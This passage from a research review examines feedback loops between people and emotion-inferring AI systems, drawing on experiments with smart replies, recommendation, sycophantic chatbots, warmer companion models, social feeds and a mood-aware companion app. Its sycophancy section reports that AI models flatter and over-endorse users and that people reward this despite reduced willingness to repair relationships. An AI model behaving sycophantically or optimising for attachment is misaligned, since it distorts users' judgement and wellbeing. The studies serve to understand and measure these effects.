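Many phones and email programs offer "smart replies", short answers that a person can send with one tap. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) tested how these affect the emotional tone of a conversation. In the first of two experiments, 219 pairs of strangers discussed a policy issue by text message, and the researchers randomly decided, separately for each person, whether they could use Google's smart replies. Smart replies made up 14.3 percent of the messages sent.

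People wrote more positively when their partner used more smart replies, even after the researchers removed any smart replies those people had sent. The estimated effect on the sentiment score was 0.208 for a partner who used only smart replies, compared with one who used none. At the average rate of use, the shift would be only about 0.03. The statistical evidence is also fairly weak. With a p-value of 0.031, chance alone would produce an effect at least this large about 3 percent of the time.

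The second experiment did not find the same spillover. Hohenstein and colleagues split 291 pairs of people into four groups, which got Google's smart replies, a positive set, a negative set or none, and scored the sentiment of each conversation from −1 to 1. Conversations with negative smart replies were more negative than those with positive ones (d = 0.35) or Google's (d = 0.32). Conversations with Google's smart replies were not significantly more positive than those with none. When the researchers scored only what people had typed themselves, excluding the smart replies, the differences between the four groups almost disappeared.

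In the experiments, suggested text consistently changed the tone of a conversation when people sent it, but results were mixed on whether it also changed what people wrote themselves. The first effect alone could cause an affect model that analyzes complete messages to misjudge a user's mood, because someone who taps "Sounds great!" may be in a hurry rather than in a good mood. Developers can discard messages they know came from suggestions, but this is harder when an assistant drafts or polishes a whole message. The experiments did not examine how people felt, so they can't show whether more positive wording came with better moods.

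How people talk to an AI may also affect how they later talk to others. In *How Human is AI?* (2026), researchers had some participants blame ChatGPT for poor performance and others encourage it to feel proud. Participants then wrote an email, without AI help, to a subordinate who had admitted skipping a required test. Those who had blamed ChatGPT expressed about 0.7 standard deviations more negative emotion in the email. The study had about 150 participants in four groups. The instructions may have put participants in a worse mood, got them used to criticising, or both. The effect came from what participants were told to write to the chatbot, not from anything it inferred about them.

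### Adjusting to what the system seems to notice

People may also change their behavior because of what they believe about a system, before it has done anything. In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) report 12 studies with 13,342 participants. In most of the studies, participants described themselves as they would when applying for a job or a college place. When people expected an AI to assess them, they presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than when they expected a person to do it.

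In one of the studies, 513 people imagined applying to a college. Those who expected an AI assessor rated their approach as more analytical (6.00 against 5.59 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.44) and less intuitive (4.20 against 4.82, d = 0.43). They also believed much more strongly that the assessor would value analytical qualities, and a statistical analysis suggested that this belief accounted for part of the effect. The effect was smaller (d = 0.30) among the 1,166 people who completed the experiment in a sample chosen to represent the US population. It was stronger among younger people.

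Another study included a group who described themselves without expecting to be assessed. Participants who expected an AI assessor called themselves more analytical than this group did, so expecting an AI had moved people away from their ordinary self-description. The study also tested the same people in two sessions at least four days apart. Those who switched from a human to an AI assessor described themselves as more analytical the second time, and those who switched the other way described themselves as less so.

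Most of these studies relied on hypothetical applications and self-descriptions. The researchers also advertised a real freelance job in two versions, one with an AI assessor and one with a human assessor, and received 278 applications. The effect was in the same direction (d = 0.25), but the researchers could not guarantee random assignment. None of the studies asked people to show or conceal a mood. If people assume that an AI undervalues feelings, they may write to it more flatly than they would to a friend, and an affect model trained on messages between friends could then wrongly infer low mood. The opposite could happen with a companion chatbot, because people may expect it to reward emotional openness.

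Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, examined behavior that is closer to what a mood-aware music service observes. They distinguish naive users from strategic ones. If U(z, b) is the enjoyment a person gets from song z when they respond with behavior b, such as skipping or liking it, then the two kinds of user choose as follows:

Naive: choose b to maximise U(z, b) for the present song.

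A strategic user chooses a way of responding that maximises the expected sum of U(zₜ, bₜ) over all T songs, given their beliefs about the algorithm.

An invented example shows how this could mislead an affect model. A user would enjoy a sad song now (3 points) but expects that playing it will lead to ten more sad songs (1 point each), while skipping it will lead to ten varied ones (2 points each). Playing it gives 3 + 10 = 13 points and skipping it gives 0 + 20 = 20, so a strategic user skips a song they would have liked. A model that treats playing sad songs as a sign of low mood then receives one fewer sign.

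To test for such behavior, Cen and colleagues built a music player and analysed data from 657 people. Each person had two five-minute listening sessions. Before the second, the researchers told some people that the algorithm would rely more on likes and dislikes, told others that it would rely more on how long they listened, and gave the rest no information. Separately, they told half of the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end and told the other half that the study was about the general population's taste.

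People told that likes mattered used likes and dislikes 1.9 times as much as people told that listening time mattered. This could partly be obedience, since people tend to press a button when someone mentions it. But promising personal recommendations also changed almost every behavior the researchers measured, which is harder to explain as obedience. In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said they adapt their behavior on real platforms. Some ignored things they liked so that they wouldn't get too many of them, and some kept separate accounts for different moods.

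Adapting to an algorithm does not always make the signal worse. Many of these listeners were trying to help the player learn their taste, and a deliberate like may be more informative than an absent-minded one. Someone who wants comfort from a chatbot could similarly describe their sadness more clearly. But how people express their tastes and moods depends on what they believe about the system, so a model trained before they formed those beliefs may be less accurate afterwards.

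Cen and colleagues chose the songs at random, so the listeners' behavior did not affect what they heard during the sessions. If the songs had responded to each person's likes, the groups would soon have heard different music, and the researchers could not have told whether the music or the description caused differences in behavior. The experiment therefore shows convincingly that people adapt, but not how the algorithm would respond to their adaptation.

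### Learning to see sadness in faces

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, ran experiments with 1,401 participants in total. The experiment most relevant to affect models tested how people judge others' emotions, not their own. In each trial, participants saw 12 faces for half a second and decided whether the group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad.

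Fifty people first judged 100 groups each and answered "more sad" 53 percent of the time. Glickman and Sharot trained an image classifier on those slightly biased answers, and it answered "more sad" 65 percent of the time. The classifier was capable of the task, since the same kind of model was 96 percent accurate when trained on correct labels. But the human answers were inconsistent, and a model that can't predict individual answers well can gain accuracy by favoring the more common one. When the researchers trained it on random labels, 53 percent of which were "more sad", it gave that answer every time.

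New participants then worked with the biased classifier. They judged each group of faces, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. When the two disagreed, they changed their answer about a third of the time. Their initial answers, given before they saw the classifier's answer for that group, also shifted. They answered "more sad" 49.9 percent of the time before working with the classifier and 56.3 percent of the time while working with it (d = 0.84). By the last block of trials, the figure was 61.4 percent.

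People who saw other humans' answers instead did not become more biased. When the researchers presented the classifier's answers as a person's, participants became more biased, but less so than when they knew the answers came from an AI. The effect therefore seems to depend on both the stronger bias in the AI's answers and how people regard AI. Accurate AI systems improved people's judgements.

This matters for affect models because many of them depend on outside observers for their labels. If those observers regularly work with a biased model, their labels may gradually shift toward its judgments, and checking the model against those labels would make it look better than it is. But the faces in the experiment were ambiguous blends that participants saw very briefly. Observers who can study a long message or a video may be harder to sway, and people have far more information when judging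 their own moods.

### Preferring the chatbot that agrees

Companion chatbots can also change how people judge their own conduct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied sycophancy, which means agreeing with users excessively or flattering them. The 11 AI models they examined endorsed users' actions 50 percent more often than humans did. They then tested how this affects users in two experiments with 1,604 people in total.

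In the first experiment, 804 people read about a conflict in which the human consensus was that the narrator had behaved badly, and a reply that either sided with the narrator or did not. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers instructed the chatbot to be sycophantic with some people and not with others. The table shows the differences sycophancy made, on seven-point scales.

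| Outcome | Written scenario | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

People rated the sycophantic replies about 9 percent higher in quality in both experiments, even though those replies made them less willing to put things right. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. An A/B test that compared the two chatbots on user ratings would therefore favor the one that made people less willing to apologize.

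These experiments compare two chatbots, so they do not show how people would have felt about their conflicts without one. Some of the difference in results may come from the less agreeable chatbot persuading people that they were wrong. The experiments also measured intentions straight after a single conversation, not whether anyone apologised. Believing that one is in the right is a judgement about one's behavior rather than a mood, though a chatbot that can change that judgement in eight exchanges could plausibly also change how someone describes their mood.

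The training experiments with simulated users could not show how often real people would approve of harmful replies. Cheng and colleagues show that ordinary people do reward at least a mild fault in a chatbot's replies, and that the effect depended little on their personality or attitude to AI. Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, describe a possible feedback loop in which people's preference for agreement keeps them using the chatbots that distort their judgement. The loop remains a proposal, since Cheng and colleagues did not train a chatbot on their participants' ratings or follow the participants through repeated use.

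Warnings seem to help only partly. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some participants saw no banner above the chat. The others saw a banner with only a notice that the chatbot was AI, a warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, or that same warning plus a statement that such agreement can harm relationships and well-being.

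Telling people the chatbot was AI made no detectable difference. The two explicit warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their belief that it was objective and their willingness to use it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But the warnings did not significantly change how strongly people believed they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. People also felt just as understood and cared for. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may influence people through those feelings, which would explain why knowing about it offers little protection.

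The paper's title slightly overstates the evidence. Before the experiment, the researchers chose 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth detecting. For belief in being right, the confidence intervals for both explicit warnings include reductions of about 0.2, so a small benefit is possible. Still, a developer could not safely assume that a notice such as "this app may misjudge your mood" would keep the app from influencing what users report.

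### Where the experiments break the loop

Each of these experiments leaves out at least one step of the loop, usually on purpose, because holding the other steps fixed lets researchers identify a cause.

| Experiment | Link it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| *On Being Told How We Feel* | A system's label changes people's reports of their own emotions | The researchers chose the label without inferring a mood |
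| Hohenstein and colleagues | Suggested text changes the tone of messages | Participants' moods, and any model that reads them |
| Goergen and colleagues | Expecting an AI assessor changes self-descriptions | How a model would interpret the changed descriptions |
| Cen and colleagues | Beliefs about an algorithm change likes and listening | An algorithm that responds, since the songs were random |
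| Glickman and Sharot | A biased model changes judgements of others' emotions | Retraining the model on the changed judgements |
| Cheng and colleagues | Flattery earns approval while worsening other outcomes | Training a chatbot on that approval |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Warnings change trust more than influence | A chatbot that adapts to what users say about it |

Multiplying the separate results won't give a reliable estimate of the strength of the whole loop, because they come from different people doing different tasks and some effects could cancel out. For example, if an app wrongly labels users as anxious, some may start calling themselves anxious while others write more cheerfully to get rid of the label. The average message might then look unchanged, even though the model has become worse at inferring the moods of both groups.

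Glickman and Sharot came closest to a closed loop. Their classifier learned from one group and then changed the judgements of another. Retraining it on the second group's answers and showing the results to a third group would have added another cycle, though only for judgements of strangers' faces.

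## Randomised trials in daily life

Half-hour laboratory sessions are too short for people to tire of a system or miss it. Several recent trials have followed people at home for days, weeks or months while randomly varying what a chatbot, a social media feed or a wellbeing app did. These trials measured mood and wellbeing more directly than most of the laboratory experiments. Almost all of them assigned the system's actions by chance rather than by inferred mood, so they test how those actions affect people's moods and how people report and express them, but not the inference that would normally choose the actions.

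### Four weeks with a warmer chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed of the chatbot trials. The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a version of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some versions were relationship-seeking, meaning they joked, expressed simulated emotion, claimed experiences of their own and showed interest in the person. Others were cold and formal.

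The researchers set how relationship-seeking the model was with a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers that they added to the model's internal activations as it processed text. Multiplying the vector by a number λ (lambda) gave five versions, from λ = −1 (the most distant) through λ = 0 (the ordinary model) to λ = +1 (the most relationship-seeking). They chose this method over written instructions, which would have been simpler, because users can get a model to abandon its instructions. When simulated users asked for a different manner, strongly steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, while models with written instructions shifted by about four points.

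People were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, and to use a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Those in the personal group marked their mood on a grid of valence and arousal before and after each chat. The policy group answered questions about the policy instead, so the mood results come from about 1,000 people.

The table compares the relationship-seeking versions with the relationship-avoiding ones, averaged over the month or measured at its end.

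| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Pleasantness of mood right after a chat | +2.5 points out of 100 |
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 points |
| How helpful the chatbot was | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 points |
| Sadness that the week's conversations had ended | +6.0 points |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 standard deviations |
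| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 standard deviations (not significant) |

The measure of emotional health combines questionnaires on depression, anxiety and general wellbeing. The estimate is fairly precise (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05), so the warmer versions probably had little effect on emotional health either way.

A developer who had kept only the mood ratings would have favored the relationship-seeking versions in an A/B test, because their gain of 2.5 points is more than four standard errors from zero. The gain shrank over time, since mood after a chat fell by 0.12 points per session with these versions and by 0.04 with the others, though the second decline may be due to chance. If both trends were linear, the gap would have narrowed from about 3.3 points in the first session to about 1.8 in the twentieth. An optimizer that chose again each day would still have chosen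 the relationship-seeking versions on the last day, because their mood ratings would still have been higher.

The optimizer would have correctly detected that warmer chatbots raised people's ratings. But those ratings compared people's mood with their mood ten minutes earlier, so they couldn't capture the sadness people felt on Friday, when the week's conversations ended. That sadness grew by 1.9 points a week across all the versions, and by more with the warmer ones. Much of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose their chatbot, so it may partly reflect the way the study ended. People also felt less and less understood over the same month.

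Choosing the most appealing version would have had a similar result. The versions at λ = 0.5 were the most engaging and produced the most attachment, while people liked the extreme versions less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 corresponded to a λ of about 0.28.

The researchers also found that, over time, 23 percent of participants liked the chatbot less but were sadder when conversations ended. They estimated that relationship-seeking versions produced this pattern in one extra person for every 23 users, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also personal. These figures depend on the direction of each person's trend and not its size, so some of these people may have changed very little.

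A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. By then, the warmth of their chatbot made no detectable difference to their emotional health or their interest in AI companionship. When the researchers said they would shut down the servers and offered a chance to say goodbye, 44 percent of the month-long users took it, and their odds of doing so were twice those of the single-session users. However, the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so the groups may have differed from the start.

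The trial set each chatbot's level of warmth at random, regardless of the user's mood. The language model could still respond to the mood in a message, as any chatbot can, but only within that level. A commercial companion might raise the level itself whenever a user seems low. The trial estimates the average effect of warmth, which could differ from its effect on people whom an affect model has identified as sad.

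Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with a relationship-seeking version rated it 13 points higher for seeming to remember their conversations. In the skin-conductance experiment, people deferred to a device because they thought it had privileged information about them. A warm manner alone might lead people to believe the same of a chatbot, and so to trust it more.

### What people talk about, and how

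The topic of a conversation can matter as much as the chatbot's manner. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 UK adults each had one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76 percent of those who discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 60 percent of the hobby group.

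Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 points lower on a combined measure of wellbeing than people who had discussed hobbies. At the follow-up the difference was 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. An optimizer that learned from scores at the end of each chat would therefore steer people away from their problems and towards hobbies. Anderson and colleagues want developers to use delayed questionnaires, on which the two kinds of conversation would have scored about equally. That would remove the incentive to change the subject, but it also means that the advice people received about their problems had no detectable lasting benefit over talking about hobbies.

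People who followed the advice improved more than people who didn't. But the same was true in the hobby group, and participants weren't randomly assigned to follow advice. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that some participants may have been more willing to change their lives, or more eager to give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. A developer who saw only the advice group could easily have credited the advice for the greater improvement.

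The model also had the personal details and questionnaire answers of half the advice group. These participants followed its advice slightly more often (78 versus 74 percent) and scored 0.05 points higher on wellbeing at the follow-up, though still no higher than the hobby group. This comparison is about as close as the chatbot trials come to testing a system that acts on information about a user's state, but the users supplied that information themselves.

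In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They varied the topic and the medium, with participants typing, talking to a neutral voice or talking to a more expressive one. Average loneliness dropped slightly, but every group used a chatbot, so the drop could have come from the season or the holidays.

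After adjusting for time spent with the chatbot, both voice groups ended slightly less lonely than the text group, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. This comparison is less secure than it looks because voice users spent longer with the chatbot (5.6 and 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text), and adjusting for something the treatment changed can undo the benefit of random assignment. At six minutes a day, for example, the adjustment compares unusually keen text users with about average users of the expressive voice. Heavier users also ended the month lonelier, but people chose how much to chat, and those who were becoming lonely may have chatted more.

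The trial is more informative about expression. Automated classifiers found the most emotional content in the typed conversations, where users more often shared problems and sought support. Because users were assigned to versions of the chatbot at random, the version must have caused the difference. An affect model that treated requests for support as signs of loneliness would have rated the users who typed as lonelier. They did end the month very slightly lonelier, but Fang and colleagues suggest that they expressed more emotion because typing is more private than speaking, especially in public.

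Comparing the groups in this way assumes that the classifiers work equally well on typed and spoken conversations. They might not, because a speaker can convey sadness with a pause or a change of tone that a transcript loses. The more expressive voice sounded happier, but its users disclosed their feelings about as much as users of the neutral voice did. Users of the neutral voice also used at least as many emotional words, by a simple count.

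In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. One version had no information about them, another had summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third had a profile based on a survey. Participants' feelings of closeness to the chatbot and their views of its competence and usefulness changed over the five days, mainly because of repeated use and less because of personalisation. A developer who only compared day one with day five of a personalised app could mistake the effects of familiarity for those of personalisation.

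Personalisation did affect people's attitudes to sharing information and how they shared it, so it could still alter the messages that an affect model analyses. The chatbot's tone could also alter them. In a two-day pilot with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues saw the model sometimes escalate the emotional content of a conversation, so they rewrote the instructions for every version to prevent this. The change was sensible for the participants' sake, but it means the main trial can't show how much such escalation would have affected users' own messages.

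### Feeds that change what people feel or write

Experiments on social media feeds began earlier and involve far more people. In January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week, and Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks*. Facebook withheld some posts containing positive words from one group of users and some containing negative words from another. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, and slightly more negative words. The largest effect was about 0.02 standard deviations. The study became notorious mostly because Facebook had not asked users for specific consent.

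The researchers called the effect emotional contagion, but they measured words and did not ask people how they felt. Their software counted words from fixed lists, so "not happy" could count as positive. Someone who sees a friend's bad news may also hold back cheerful holiday news without feeling any sadder. People who saw fewer positive posts also used more negative words, which gives some support to contagion because simple copying would not explain it. But a wish to fit in with the general tone could. Kross and colleagues (2019) later compared the emotion words in people's Facebook posts with the feelings the same people reported, and found no reliable relation. The 2012 experiment is therefore good evidence of a tiny change in what people wrote, but weak evidence that their moods changed.

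In more recent feed experiments, researchers ask people directly how they feel. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used a browser extension to rearrange people's X feeds. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to political opponents or antidemocratic attitudes. For a week, the extension moved these posts down for some people and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their ordinary feeds. In all, 1,256 people completed the study. *Science* published it in 2025.

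Small surveys in the feed asked how angry, sad, calm or excited people felt, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Emotion | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sad | −3.7 | +4.4 |
| Calm or excited | no significant change | no significant change |

In a survey after the experiment, neither change had a significant effect on emotions. The effects may have faded quickly, as Piccardi and colleagues believe, but the surveys also differed. The later one asked how often people had felt each emotion while reading social media over the past week, with only five possible answers. The in-feed surveys appeared where the extension had just added or removed a hostile post, which is where any effect should be largest. If a feed learned from such momentary ratings, they could easily overstate its effect on how people felt over a week.

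People's moods changed, but they did not share or like posts at significantly different rates or spend significantly different amounts of time on X. An affect model that relied on these measures would probably have missed the anger. Stanford University (2025) reports that the researchers are now looking at similar interventions to improve mental health, where missing such changes in mood would be a practical problem.

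A much longer experiment found less. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative ranking algorithms on Facebook, X and Reddit with 9,386 people for six months around the 2024 US election. The algorithms promoted constructive posts, for example, or added news from reliable sources. Taken together, they had no detectable effect on wellbeing. They slightly reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties, by 0.027 standard deviations, and slightly worsened people's reported experiences of social media, by 0.038.

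Two of the five algorithms largely caused the worse experiences. One added news, and the other replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes. People also spent about 20 more seconds a day on X, so time on a platform would have been a poor guide to whether they were enjoying social media. The experiment altered only desktop feeds, which make up a minority of most people's use, and an algorithm that also ran on phones might have stronger effects. As in the X experiment, the algorithms judged posts and took no account of how the reader felt.

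### Randomising every message

The trials so far gave each person one treatment and kept to it. A wellbeing app makes a new decision every time it could send a message, and a message that helps on a bad day may be a nuisance on a good one. A micro-randomised trial tests this by randomly deciding, at each of these moments, whether to send the message. One person can then contribute dozens or hundreds of comparisons. If A is 1 when the app sends a message and 0 when it doesn't, S is the person's state beforehand and Y is their next mood rating, the effect for people in state s is

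effect(s) = average Y when A = 1 and S = s − average Y when A = 0 and S = s

Moods with and without messages need to be compared because moods drift back towards their usual level anyway. Suppose people who average 4 out of 10 one week average 5.5 the next week without messages and 5.7 with them. Mood rises by 1.7 points in those who get messages, but the messages account for only 0.2 of that. If people who average 9 fall to 8.2 without messages and 8.1 with them, the messages do this group slight harm.

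These numbers are invented, but a real trial found a similar pattern. *Assessing Real-Time Moderation for Developing Adaptive Mobile Health Interventions for Medical Interns* (NeCamp, Sen and colleagues, 2020) reports on 1,565 doctors in their first year of training in the United States, who were part of the Intern Health Study, a long-running project on stress among new doctors. Each week for six months, an app randomly sent each intern messages about mood, physical activity or sleep, or sent none. The messages improved mood more after a week of low mood than after a week of good mood, when they seemed if anything to lower it.

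That result supports the idea of a mood-aware app, which is to act when people feel low. But the interns had rated their own moods every day, whereas an app that infers mood would send some messages to people who don't feel low. In the example of a thousand users, only 63 percent of the people the model flagged were in low mood. If messages add 0.2 points for those people and subtract 0.1 for the other 37 percent, the average benefit is 0.09 points, less than half the 0.2 points that perfect inference would achieve. The benefit would shrink further if users in low mood learned to sound cheerful, as in change B.

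A micro-randomised trial also measures a message's effect on people who have already received the app's other messages. An intern who gets messages in most weeks may read the next one differently from an intern who gets them every day. The decline that Kirk and colleagues found over 20 sessions suggests that earlier exposure can matter, so a developer who finds that one message helps should be careful about sending ten times as many.

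### When asking changes the answer

All of these trials except Facebook's rely on asking people how they feel, which can change their answers. Shrout, Stadler and colleagues (2018), in *Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports*, tested this in four field experiments by randomly varying when people first answered. People answering for the first time tended to report stronger symptoms and feelings than people who had answered before. The bias was larger for inner states than for behavior, and for negative states than for positive ones.

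A wellbeing app that asks about distress at sign-up is therefore likely to record a high first score, followed by an improvement it did not cause. An affect model trained on those first answers would also learn a slightly different relation between words and ratings from the one that holds a week later. Measurement would cause this drift before the app had acted on anyone's mood.

The bias may help explain why loneliness fell in both groups in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), a week-long study of daily chatbot conversations, even though the control group did not talk to the chatbot. The researchers suggest that the daily check-ins may have felt caring and supportive, but people may also have overstated their loneliness at first. The chatbot group was still significantly less lonely than the control group on four of the seven days, so the daily questions do not account for the whole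 effect. However, the analysis left out anyone who missed a day, and those people may have benefited less.

Asking more often does not necessarily make the answers worse. Eisele and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 163 students to answer 30 or 60 questions three, six or nine times a day for two weeks. Longer questionnaires were more of a burden and produced fewer and poorer data, but asking more often did not have these effects. This is reassuring about studies like the Korean one, which prompted students 10 to 15 times a day, but the finding concerns how carefully people answer, not whether their moods or standards shift.

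The students' answers also had no consequences for them. A wellbeing app responds to what people report, which may lead them to change their answers. Testing for this would require two groups who answer the same questions equally often, with an app that acts on only one group's answers.

When both groups in a trial answer the same questions on the same schedule, the effects of asking mostly cancel out when the groups are compared. They don't cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, which is often the only comparison a company has. They can also remain in a randomised trial if the treatment changes how people respond to questions, for example because a chatbot has taught them over a month to describe their feelings.

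### Why trials rarely test the affect model itself

Random assignment shows whether an action changed what people report or express, but not by itself whether it changed how they felt. A difference between two groups' ratings combines any change in mood with any direct change in how people report it. The 2.5-point difference in the trial by Kirk and colleagues could reflect better moods, or could partly reflect people giving kinder ratings because the chatbot had just been friendly.

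In the experiment on X, about three-quarters of the participants said they had not noticed any effect on their experience, and only their negative emotions changed. Real changes in feeling are a more plausible explanation for this than participants trying to please the researchers, because to do that they would have needed to know what the researchers had done. The Facebook experiment provides no similar evidence because it measured only the words people posted.

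To test whether an affect model has become less accurate, researchers need the model to estimate mood in two groups, one where the system acts on its estimates and one where it doesn't, and they need people in both groups to report their moods at the same moments. In most of these trials, researchers had no reason to do this. They wanted to know whether a chatbot or a feed was good for people, which they could measure with a questionnaire and no affect model. Fang and colleagues did run classifiers on their participants' conversations, but used them to compare what the groups expressed.

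Such trials would be less expensive than one might expect. With one independent reading per person, a trial would need about 1,100 people per group to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 80 to 75 percent. Kirk and colleagues had about 200 people discussing personal matters at each level of warmth, which is too few for that, though their repeated sessions would have helped. Detecting a fall from 80 to 71 percent, as in change B, would take only about 350 people per group.

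The criterion for the model's accuracy, people's own reports of their moods, is harder to fix. If people who had learned to sound cheerful also hid their low moods on the trial's questionnaire, even a large, perfectly randomised trial would make it look as if acting on people's moods had made the model better at reading them.

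## Diaries, conversation logs and platform records

In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected an affect model's estimates and people's own ratings from the same moments, but only in a group where the system acted. For 14 days, 19 people used PAIR, a companion chatbot that inferred their moods from what they told it and based its advice partly on those moods. They sent it new messages a few hours later. No other known study of daily use covers as much of this loop of inference, advice and new messages.

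Records from commercial products cover far more people. They show what users typed, clicked and approved of, but seldom how anyone felt.

### Two weeks with PAIR

In a PAIR session, the user types or speaks about something that happened and rates their valence, arousal and sense of control from 1 to 9. Meanwhile, the language model Claude Opus 4.8 estimates the same three numbers from the description and from what PAIR has stored about the person. Users give their ratings before they see anything the model has inferred, so the inferences can't influence those ratings. PAIR then suggests changing the situation, turning attention elsewhere, seeing the event differently, or easing the reaction itself, for example by breathing slowly. The choice depends mainly on how intense the emotion seems and how much control the person has over the situation. After about ten turns of conversation, the user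 rates their mood again and the model makes a second estimate.

Quan and colleagues recruited 24 people, but five withdrew. The other 19, aged 18 to 33, completed 1,093 sessions, about four a day each. The table compares the model's estimates with the participants' ratings.

| | Valence | Control | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation before the conversation | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| Correlation after the conversation | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
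| Average size of error before | 1.20 | 1.30 | 1.65 |
| Average size of error after | 1.12 | 1.19 | 1.96 |
| Average of estimate minus rating before | +0.21 | −0.06 | −0.13 |
| Average of estimate minus rating after | −0.13 | −0.39 | −1.10 |

The first correlation for valence is about the same as the winning entry's in the 2026 competition, but the one for arousal is less than half as high. PAIR's users were describing events rather than answering a question about their feelings. PAIR also converted speech to text before estimating anything, which discarded tone of voice.

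The valence correlation fell from 0.67 to 0.61, probably because the ratings moved closer together rather than because the estimates became less accurate. Valence rose by 1.34 points on average in sessions that began at 4 or lower, and fell by 0.11 in those that began at 7 or higher. Correlations tend to shrink when the values being compared are less spread out, even if the estimates are just as good. The average size of the valence error fell slightly.

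The change for arousal is harder to dismiss. People's own arousal ratings rose by 0.334 points on average during a session. If the averages cover the same sessions, the change in the model's estimates must have been

0.334 + (−1.097 − (−0.129)) = −0.634

The model inferred that people had become calmer, but they reported becoming more activated. For valence, the same calculation gives an estimated improvement of 0.18 points, while people reported 0.53, so the model did not simply overestimate the benefit of its own advice.

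This could have happened even if the conversations caused no drift in how people expressed their moods, because the model's two tasks were different. It made its first estimate from a description of an event. For the second, it used that description, its first estimate and the whole conversation, but no fresh message, to estimate how the conversation had changed the person's mood. It may, for example, have tended to predict that supportive conversations calm people down. This was true of people who started out anxious, whose arousal fell by 0.55 points, but arousal rose by 0.78 points in people who started out dejected and by 0.91 in those who started out calm. The conversation may also have changed how people rated themselves, and Quan and colleagues acknowledge that its framing could have influenced the later ratings.

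Without a comparison group, it is also uncertain whether PAIR caused the improvement in mood. Very low ratings tend to be followed by higher ones anyway, and describing a bad day might have helped without any advice. Quan and colleagues suggest comparing PAIR with unguided journaling. The study does not show that choosing advice by inferred mood was useful, either. The average gain in valence ranged from 0.37 to 0.67 points across the four kinds of advice, and the differences were not statistically significant. Because PAIR gave different kinds of advice in different situations, even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret.

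### Learning how to write to PAIR

The interviews provide better evidence that people changed how they expressed themselves. Eight of the 19 participants said that PAIR identified roughly the right emotion but misjudged its strength. One explained, "I'm just trying to vent. I'm not actually mad." Another, P12, found that the companion exaggerated her feelings, so she softened her wording. P18 began to state her emotions more explicitly because PAIR's readings of her seemed too flat.

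Both women changed how they put their moods into words because of how the system had responded, as users did in change B. But P12 and P18 were trying to get PAIR to infer their moods correctly, not to hide them. Their adjustments may have made the estimates more accurate, at least while the model interpreted words in the same way.

But PAIR was adjusting too. Every night it summarised the day's sessions, including users' corrections and any consistent gap between its estimates and their ratings, and used the summary in later estimates. Suppose P12's arousal is 6 and the model reads her usual wording as 8. She softens her wording until the model reads it as 6. If the summary then leads the model to lower its estimates for her by two points, it will estimate 4. Nothing in the study shows that this happened, but P12 did notice the companion using calmer language after her corrections. She couldn't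 tell whether the model had improved or whether, as she put it, "I interacted with it better."

Nine participants described adapting their wording or their approach to the conversation. One tried to use as few words as possible. Another kept his opening messages short because he knew PAIR would ask for more, and a third shared less because the advice had become repetitive. Across all participants, the average length of the opening description fell from 70 characters in the first week to 49 in the second.

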